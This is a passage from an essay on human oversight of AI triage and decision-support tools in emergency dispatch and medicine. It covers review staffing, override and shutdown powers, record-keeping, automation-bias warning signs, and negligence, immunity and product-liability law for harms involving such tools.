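The argument for requiring a signature is that people read a document more carefully when their name will be on it. A signatory can also demand changes, and an investigator knows whom to question. These benefits depend on how much power the signatory has. New York's rule did not expressly let reviewers block a tool by refusing to sign, and it accepted an assessment that was only "substantially completed". The assessment had to cover risks to public safety, but an agency had to stop using the tool only if the assessment found discriminatory or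 biased outcomes, so it could have kept using software that delayed ambulances equally for everyone.

A signature on those terms might do little more than identify someone to blame. It adds control if the tool stays off until the person signs, and if that person has seen the results of the silent period and can attach conditions. One signature may not be enough, because the medical director can judge the threshold but often can't hire dispatchers. Whoever controls the staffing budget should therefore sign a commitment to provide time for review. It is fair to test signatories by asking what they have refused or sent back, though people who have worked only with good tools may have had no reason to refuse one.

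### Staffing the review

Suppose a dispatcher receives 40 prompts in a shift, and checking each one properly, by asking one more question and reading the transcript, takes 45 seconds. She needs 30 minutes (40 × 45 = 1,800 seconds), but the roster allows 10. She can check 13 prompts properly and accept the other 27 unread, or spend 15 seconds on each, which is barely enough to read the prompt.

Twelve dispatchers on shift receive 480 prompts. If 5% are wrong, there are 24 errors. Suppose a proper check catches three-quarters of the errors it covers, and dispatchers never reject a correct prompt.

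| | 30 minutes each | 10 minutes each, a third of prompts checked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 18 | 6 |
| Errors accepted | 6 | 18 |
| Prompts accepted | 96% | 99% |

Cutting the checking time triples the number of errors that get through. It also raises the acceptance rate, which a manager could easily mistake for growing confidence in a good tool. Dispatchers would let fewer errors through if they could tell which 13 prompts most needed checking.

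The service has three honest ways to deal with the gap. It can provide the missing 20 minutes per dispatcher, which totals four hours, or half of one person's eight-hour shift. It can raise the threshold until only about 13 prompts appear, and lose most of the suggestions. Or it can admit that nobody reviews two-thirds of the prompts, and treat those transfers as automated decisions, with all the legal consequences. It cannot defensibly leave the roster at 10 minutes while stating in the impact assessment that dispatchers review every prompt.

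Even 30 minutes can be too little if they come at the wrong time, because a dispatcher has to check each prompt while the caller is on the line. A quiet half-hour at four in the morning doesn't help with the prompts at six in the evening. Checking a large number of alerts also wears people down. In April 2025 two men allegedly brought guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where staff searched spectators whom AI scanners had flagged. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that tiredness and many false alarms may have made the staff complacent.

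Decisions that can take longer leave time for a second reviewer. The EDPS distinguishes a reviewer who checks a colleague's decision from one who judges the case without knowing the colleague's answer. For isolation orders, the separate judgement is worth the extra work, because a second doctor who has seen both the score and the first doctor's signature has two reasons to agree. Reviewing a sample of cases afterwards takes less work and can reveal patterns, but it comes too late to help the people in the sample and leaves the other cases unchecked.

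### Overriding and stopping the tool

A written right to override has little effect if managers discourage its use. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the assigned category. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, advisers had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

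To avoid this, the service should make overriding the tool as easy as accepting its recommendation, set no target for acceptance, and treat a mistaken override no more harshly than a mistaken acceptance. It should also be careful about which results it praises. The EDPS cites experiments in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not the employer had stated those interests. Dispatchers who hear every week how many ambulances the nurse line has saved will infer that their managers want more calls sent there.

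A service that doesn't penalize staff for overriding the tool still has good reason to study overrides and share the lessons, preferably without naming anyone. When the Swedish dispatchers disagreed with the tool, they were wrong more often than it was. Training should include real examples of the tool's failures, since research cited by the EDPS found that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias.

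Staff also need a way to stop the tool, and enough time to use it. In the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car, the software first warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, as Chiodo and colleagues recount. She had been looking away from the road, but even an attentive driver could have done little with that warning.

For the nurse-line tool, any dispatcher could hide the prompts at her own desk, and the shift supervisor could turn them off for the whole room. Only the medical director should be able to restart the tool after a safety concern. The supervisor needs clear criteria for turning the prompts off, such as a transcription failure or several wrong suggestions of the same kind in one shift. Dispatchers would then go back to the written protocol, which they will use badly if they have not worked from it alone for a year. One shift a month without prompts would keep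 them in practice and let the service compare their work with and without the tool.

### Records that show who decided

A court or inquiry will want to reconstruct what happened on a particular call. The service should save:

- what the software suggested, and when the suggestion appeared
- the software version and the threshold in use
- what the person actually saw, preferably as an image of the screen, because a score in a database may never have been displayed
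- the decision, with the name of the person who made it and the time
- a short reason, where time allows

The reason given for a decision is the hardest part to get right. "Agree with AI" is useless as evidence. "Better lying down, speech clear, daughter staying with him" takes a few seconds longer to write and makes it fairly clear that the dispatcher considered the father's condition. The service could require a reason for a random one in twenty decisions, including both acceptances and overrides, rather than only for overrides. An isolation order should always include reasons, whatever the software recommended.

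Records are less conclusive when a person and the software have gone back and forth. Chiodo and colleagues argue that even complete logs may not reveal how much the person contributed, because each answer changes the software's next question, which in turn changes how the person thinks. They see an unavoidable trade-off, since the set-ups that give people the most influence also make it hardest to say who was responsible. Saving the person's view before and after the exchange would reduce the problem, because an investigator could at least see whether the person changed their mind, if not exactly why.

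In an emergency, the service should still save everything except the reason automatically and at the time, since nobody can reliably reconstruct a screen or a software version from memory. The incident commander at the burning warehouse could give her reason over a recorded radio channel by saying "Man seen at window, staying in." If she has no time for that, she can write a note afterwards, ideally before she learns how the incident ended, because knowing that the roof fell will affect what she remembers. The system should record when she wrote the note and never let it replace an earlier entry. Software should not draft the reason for her, because it could produce a convincing one whether or not she had thought about the warning.

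EU deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but an inquest or lawsuit may begin later than that. Data protection law discourages keeping everything indefinitely, so the service could preserve records longer when a patient dies, someone complains or a review finds a serious error.

### Warning signs in daily use

The EDPS recommends regular outside audits that cover the staff as well as the software. One such audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As with dispatchers, that figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were exercising judgement. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their tools, so the signs below are reasons to investigate, not proven measures of failure.

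| Warning sign | What it may mean | A more innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accept almost every suggestion | Nobody is really reviewing them | The tool is nearly always right |
| Staff accept within two or three seconds | They press the button without reading | The cases are obvious, or staff decided before the prompt appeared |
| Overrides fall when calls are waiting | Staff have no time to disagree | Busy periods bring simpler calls |
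| Overrides fall after a manager comments on them | Staff fear a penalty | The comment corrected a common mistake |
| Recorded reasons repeat the software's wording | Staff adopted the output as their own view | Staff agreed after checking and saved time by copying |
| Nobody can name who approved the threshold | The vendor's default is settling cases | Someone approved it but kept poor records |
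| Staff have never switched the tool off, even in a drill | They don't know how, or can no longer work without it | The tool is new and has been reliable |
| Most reasons are dated after a complaint | Staff are justifying decisions in hindsight | The emergency left no time for notes |

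## Working out who answers after a harm

Suppose the dizzy father in the invented call was having a stroke, and he died before the nurse could get an ambulance to him. The dispatcher had accepted the software's suggestion. His family could bring a claim against the dispatcher, the ambulance service, the contractor that runs the nurse line or the company that made the software. For most of these claims they would have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant owed the father a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused his death by that failure.

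### What an emergency service owes a caller

In February 1991 a London doctor called an ambulance for a patient with asthma, and the control room answered "okay doctor". The Court of Appeal's *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors* (2000) recounts that the ambulance took 34 minutes to cover 6.5 miles and that a crew member falsified the arrival time. The patient suffered a respiratory arrest. The trial judge found that the ambulance should have come at least 14 minutes sooner, which would very probably have prevented the arrest, and awarded the patient £362,377.

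The ambulance service argued on appeal that, like a fire brigade, it only had to avoid making things worse, but it lost. According to the case summary *Kent v Griffiths and others*, the court regarded ambulances as part of the health service, so their staff owe patients a duty similar to that of doctors and nurses. The patient had also relied on the control room's assurances. Her doctor would probably have asked her husband to drive her to hospital if anyone had admitted how long the wait would be.

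English fire brigades have no common law duty to answer a call or to arrive on time, but they are liable if they increase the danger, for instance by turning off a building's sprinklers. If a commander withdrew a crew because of a false collapse warning, the building's owner would therefore rarely have a claim against the brigade. The owner might have one if the commander shut off the sprinklers on a tool's advice. The brigade does, however, owe its firefighters the ordinary duties of an employer.

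The father's family would have a harder case than the asthma patient in *Kent v Griffiths*. Nobody promised them an ambulance, and Lord Woolf stressed that in *Kent* there was "no question of an ambulance not being available". Courts are more reluctant to judge how a service allocates scarce resources, and the service would probably describe its nurse-line threshold as that kind of allocation. This argument might protect a threshold that the medical director chose after weighing the errors. It is much weaker for a service that never tested the software on its own calls, or for a dispatcher who ignored slurred speech.

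Washington State reached a similar result to England's through different legal reasoning. Under the "public duty doctrine", a government's duty to the public as a whole gives no individual a right to sue. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), a woman called 911 for her husband, who was having a heart attack three blocks from a fire station. Crews assumed the call came from a nearby nursing home and went there first, so they took about 16 minutes to reach him. The court held that the city owed the couple a duty of reasonable care once it undertook to respond.

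### Immunity and the safest button to press

Even where a duty of care exists, a statute may prevent the family from enforcing it. In most US states, dispatchers and first responders are immune from liability for ordinary negligence, according to FindLaw's *Can I Sue a 911 Dispatcher?*. The family would then usually have to prove gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and accepting a sensible-looking suggestion from the software is hardly either. Managers who keep using software they know misses strokes come closer to meeting that standard.

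North Carolina's immunity also covers companies. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Limitation of liability* protects call centres, their employees and their "vendors" from claims over operating the 911 system, unless they were grossly negligent or worse. The maker of a call-triage tool could plausibly rely on that protection, although the legislature may have been thinking of telephone equipment suppliers.

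Some states tie protection from liability to following a protocol. The Florida Senate's *Emergency Medical Dispatch Act* (2003) presumes that certain people who use emergency dispatch protocols were not negligent. In Nevada's smaller counties, a volunteer dispatcher is immune if she "in good faith, followed the protocols" that a medical director approved, according to Justia's copy of *NRS 41.507* (2022).

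Such rules can make it legally safer to accept the software's advice than to override it, even when the user believes the advice is probably wrong. Suppose a Nevada volunteer thinks there is a 60% chance that the software has underrated a call's urgency, and the approved protocol tells her to use the code the software assigns. If she uses it and the patient dies, she keeps her immunity. If she sends the only ambulance anyway and a different patient dies waiting, she may lose her immunity.

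The incentive is weaker for paid staff, whose employers normally bear the cost, but those employers also write the rules and decide whom to discipline. The medical director can largely remove the incentive by writing into the protocol that dispatchers may raise a call's urgency on their own judgement, so that such an override also follows the protocol.

William Yurek died of a heart attack in Seattle in 2021 after medics waited outside for police because of a caution note on his address that concerned a previous tenant. The city agreed to pay $1.86 million, according to CBS News' *Seattle to pay $1.86 million after man dies of a heart attack*. No AI was involved, but the medics who acted on the note were not the people who had left it in the system. KTVZ's *Seattle to pay nearly $2M in man's death* reports that the family's lawyer praised the medics who "broke protocol" to go in after about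 20 minutes, and that caution notes now expire after 365 days unless someone reviews and renews them.

### The Hogan lawsuit and the problem of causation

Pamela Hogan's estate brought the real case closest to the family's claim, but her 2022 call came before Seattle introduced AI prompts. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* nonetheless lists a wrongful death lawsuit among the software's harms.

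Hogan's estate accused the city and its ambulance contractor, AMR, of gross negligence, according to Beekman in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle's 911 call triage under scrutiny*. Both denied causing her death. Hogan had called about knee pain, and the medical examiner's office reported probable heart disease as the cause of death, without an autopsy. Someone used her phone two days after her 911 calls, which suggested that she lived at least that long after the missed ambulance. The estate's medical experts replied that lying immobile for hours had probably worsened her heart condition.

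The judge refused to dismiss the case, even though the contract had allowed the long wait, and found that the city owed Hogan a duty of care. He also left open whether the city was responsible for what its contractor did. The estate then dropped the city from the lawsuit and, within hours, settled with AMR on confidential terms, so no jury decided who was at fault (Beekman, 2026, *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait*). AMR also paid for the city's defence. Washington's cities must disclose their settlements, but Seattle was no longer a party to this one, so the public never learned how much AMR paid.

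The father's family could also lose on causation, even if everyone had plainly been careless. Suppose 30 in 100 patients with his kind of stroke die when an ambulance comes at once, and 40 in 100 die after a delay like his. The delay accounts for 10 of those 40 deaths, so there is a 25% chance that it caused his. Courts usually require more than 50%. England's highest court has refused to compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, while some US states, including Washington, allow such compensation in medical cases. In its appeal against a $30.5 million verdict over another emergency response, Seattle similarly argues that the victim, Antonio Mays Jr., had only a 5–10% chance of surviving whatever the medics did, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle appeals $30.5M verdict over EMS response in CHOP shooting death* (2026).

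### Doctors who follow or reject advice

For a clinician, the central question is usually whether a reasonably careful colleague could have made the same decision in the circumstances. AI advice is one of those circumstances and does not set or replace the standard. Countries apply this standard differently. American juries choose between experts hired by the two sides, while German courts rely heavily on independent experts appointed by the court. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision and whether that opinion is logical.

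Hardly any real verdicts on AI advice exist, so researchers have used mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality. The study's exact percentages are in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). Some of the same researchers later showed 282 people a case in which AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed, and varied how often the radiologist had looked at the scan, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

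| Radiologist who missed a brain bleed | Mock jurors who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| 2025 study: no AI | 56.3% |
| 2025 study: AI missed it too | 50.0% |
| 2025 study: AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% |
| 2025 study: AI found it | 72.9% |
| 2026 study: AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, afterwards | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 study: AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after | 53% |

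The share was about 23 points higher when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI than when both made the same mistake. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits would therefore order another test whenever the software flags something. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, pointed out that this subjects patients to anxiety and extra procedures. The experiments also leave out the radiologist who rightly rejects a false alarm, because that patient has no reason to sue, so juries will mostly see overrides that went wrong.

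The 2026 result gives hospitals a practical reason to have radiologists form a view before they see the software's answer. But reading each scan twice takes time that the doctor with forty seconds in the resuscitation room does not have.

Findings on treatment advice are more mixed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used the case of a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made that decision.

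| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US public | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 |

Participants rated doctors highest when they followed AI advice that matched standard care, and lowest when they rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. German physicians, who resemble the experts German courts appoint, also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31). These results suggest that following AI advice is legally safer than many doctors fear. But every average was above the midpoint of the scale, participants read a short scenario instead of watching a trial, and the data date from 2023 and 2024, when people were less used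 to medical AI.

One physician interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) feared that documenting whether a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation could affect liability. Experience may ease such worries. According to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some NHS radiologists were wary of disagreeing with chest X-ray software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it, reasoning that they knew the patient's history, which the software lacked.

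### The company that made the software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. If a defect causes death or injury, the maker is liable even if it took all reasonable care. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the maker has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes that the product is defective, so once the AI Act's duties apply, they should help families.

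The father's family would still have to show more than that the tool made a wrong suggestion. A tool that misjudges 2 callers in 100 may be safer than the dispatchers it advises, and the Directive does not specify what error rate would make it less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court might more easily find a defect in a specific error, such as a transcript that turned "slurred" into "slow".

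The Directive makes that easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link, though the maker can try to rebut this. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, welcomes the presumption because it shifts the burden to the developer. To get it, the family must first show that the defect or the link is at least likely, so suspicion alone is not enough.

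If both a defect and the dispatcher's carelessness caused the death, her carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the family. The maker can only seek a contribution from the ambulance service afterwards. The maker therefore cannot avoid liability by pointing out that a human made the final decision. But the Directive does not cover claims against a service that sets a reckless threshold on software that works as described. National negligence law governs those claims, and the European Commission withdrew a proposal to make them easier to bring when they involve AI. The Directive also does not apply in Great Britain, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software.

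No US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Courts apply general product liability and negligence law, and they have disagreed about whether software is a product. A maker that sells to doctors can often argue that it had to warn only the doctor, not the patient. Federal approval can also block state claims over the highest-risk medical devices, but most decision support reaches the market by less stringent routes that usually leave such claims open.

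American judges sometimes treat omitting a precaution as negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss (*B* < *P* × *L*). Suppose the maker could have held back the prompt until the dispatcher had asked about the patient's speech, and that this would have prevented one death every ten years for a one-off cost of $50,000. If a court valued each death at $5 million, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year (0.1 × $5 million), ten times the cost of the precaution.

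The dispatcher can also fail the same test, because she could have asked about his speech in ten seconds. The test would not require her to check what the model had inferred from the daughter's tone of voice. As Htin argues, the burden of checking something that people cannot perceive is practically infinite, so failing to check it is not careless.

### Gaps in responsibility and people who absorb blame

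The law can make a company pay for harm without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote and that its maker may be unable to foresee. Matthias concluded that neither the maker nor the operator can then fairly be held responsible, so society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

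The argument is weaker for a triage tool than for a machine that acts alone, because a person can still refuse the tool's suggestion. It also leaves out that people can know how often errors will happen without knowing whom they will affect. In the earlier example, a threshold of 80 steered 18 of 900 callers who urgently needed an ambulance towards a nurse. The medical director who approved the threshold could have known that it would misdirect some callers like the father, though not that he would be one of them. Someone who accepts a known error rate can fairly be held accountable for that choice, whether the errors come from a model or a printed protocol.

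In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for avoiding gaps in responsibility. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under "tracing", at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

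On this account, a nurse-line tool fails tracking if its suggestion changes with a strong accent but not with slurred speech. It fails tracing if the dispatcher has had only an hour's training, the medical director never saw the test results, and the engineers think the hospital checks everything. Adding a button for the dispatcher fixes neither failure. A well-tested tool could meet both conditions even when nobody reviews each output, so this kind of control differs from the review that many laws require. The account is hard to apply when the people involved have conflicting reasons. The medical director may want every possible stroke to get an ambulance at once, while the service's managers want to keep one free for the next cardiac arrest, and the tracking condition does not settle which reason should prevail.

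In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, while the human protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Green raised the same danger in objecting to token oversight, where the person with the final say may take the blame for the tool's errors.

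The Uber crash mentioned earlier fits this pattern. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls her a "liability sponge". The charge had some basis, because she had been streaming a television show, but the company had given her the kind of passive monitoring task that people do badly.

Cases like these show that it can happen, but not how often. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for four invented accidents among the victim, the user, the company that deployed an AI system and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not legally bear any, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user, the victim or both, rather than all of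 it going to the company.

Much of this was arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, 26 of 95 judgements still shifted extra fault away from the company, to the user in 16 and to the victim in 13, with some overlap. So the user sometimes takes on extra blame, but only in a minority of cases. None of the scenarios involved a trained employee on duty, whom jurors might judge more harshly or more leniently.

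Dispatchers can end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. They usually don't have to pay damages, because their employers or legal immunities protect them, but they can lose a job or a certificate, face an inquest and hear their recorded voice on the news.

### One answerable person, or those who chose the tool?

The case for making one person answerable is strongest during the emergency. A crew in a burning warehouse needs one person giving orders. A family needs someone who must explain what happened, and people check more carefully when they will have to account for what they did. If eight people share responsibility, each may reasonably assume that another has checked.

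The people who chose and configured the tool can be held responsible for a different reason. They had months to test it, they saw its errors across thousands of calls, and they can prevent many more by changing one setting. This remains true even if the dispatcher is punished. Participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues seem to agree. In 84% of comparisons between two parties that had unintentionally contributed to the harm, they assigned at least as much fault to the party with more of the duty and ability to prevent it as to the other.

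Much of the conflict disappears once command during an emergency is separated from accountability afterwards. The commander can have sole authority for 20 seconds without carrying sole blame for two years. An investigation into the father's death could divide responsibility according to what it finds:

| Finding | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|
| The daughter mentioned slurred speech, and the dispatcher heard it and transferred the call anyway | The dispatcher |
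| The transcript left out "slurred", and the dispatcher had 15 seconds to check the prompt | The maker, and the manager who set the roster |
| The silent trial had revealed missed strokes, and the service used the same threshold anyway | The medical director |
| An update changed the scores, and nobody told the service | The maker |
| The nurse ordered an ambulance, and it came four hours later | The contractor, and whoever removed the time limit |

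Dividing fault this way could leave the family having to pursue five defendants. Under "joint and several liability", an injured person can collect the full amount from any party at fault, and that party must then recover the others' shares. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying this rule to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. If it applied to every user, a slightly careless dispatcher could be liable for the whole sum. A safer version would have the service pay the family first and then recover what it can from the contractor and the maker.

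That arrangement needs two things that are often missing. First, people must be able to bring claims against the service, but many US states protect the service as well as its staff. A legislature could remove the service's immunity and keep the dispatcher's. Second, the service needs contracts that let it recover money from its suppliers, and a small city may have little power to refuse a vendor's cap on liability.

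The arrangement would still not cover some deaths. The tool may have been as accurate as any available, the dispatcher may have asked the right questions, and the father may have shown no sign of a stroke until after the transfer. In that case, his family could not get compensation under negligence law, and could get it under strict liability only if the software was defective. A no-fault scheme could pay them. New Zealand has one for injuries caused by medical treatment, but in return it largely bars patients from suing for compensation, so families lose one way to force a service to explain itself.
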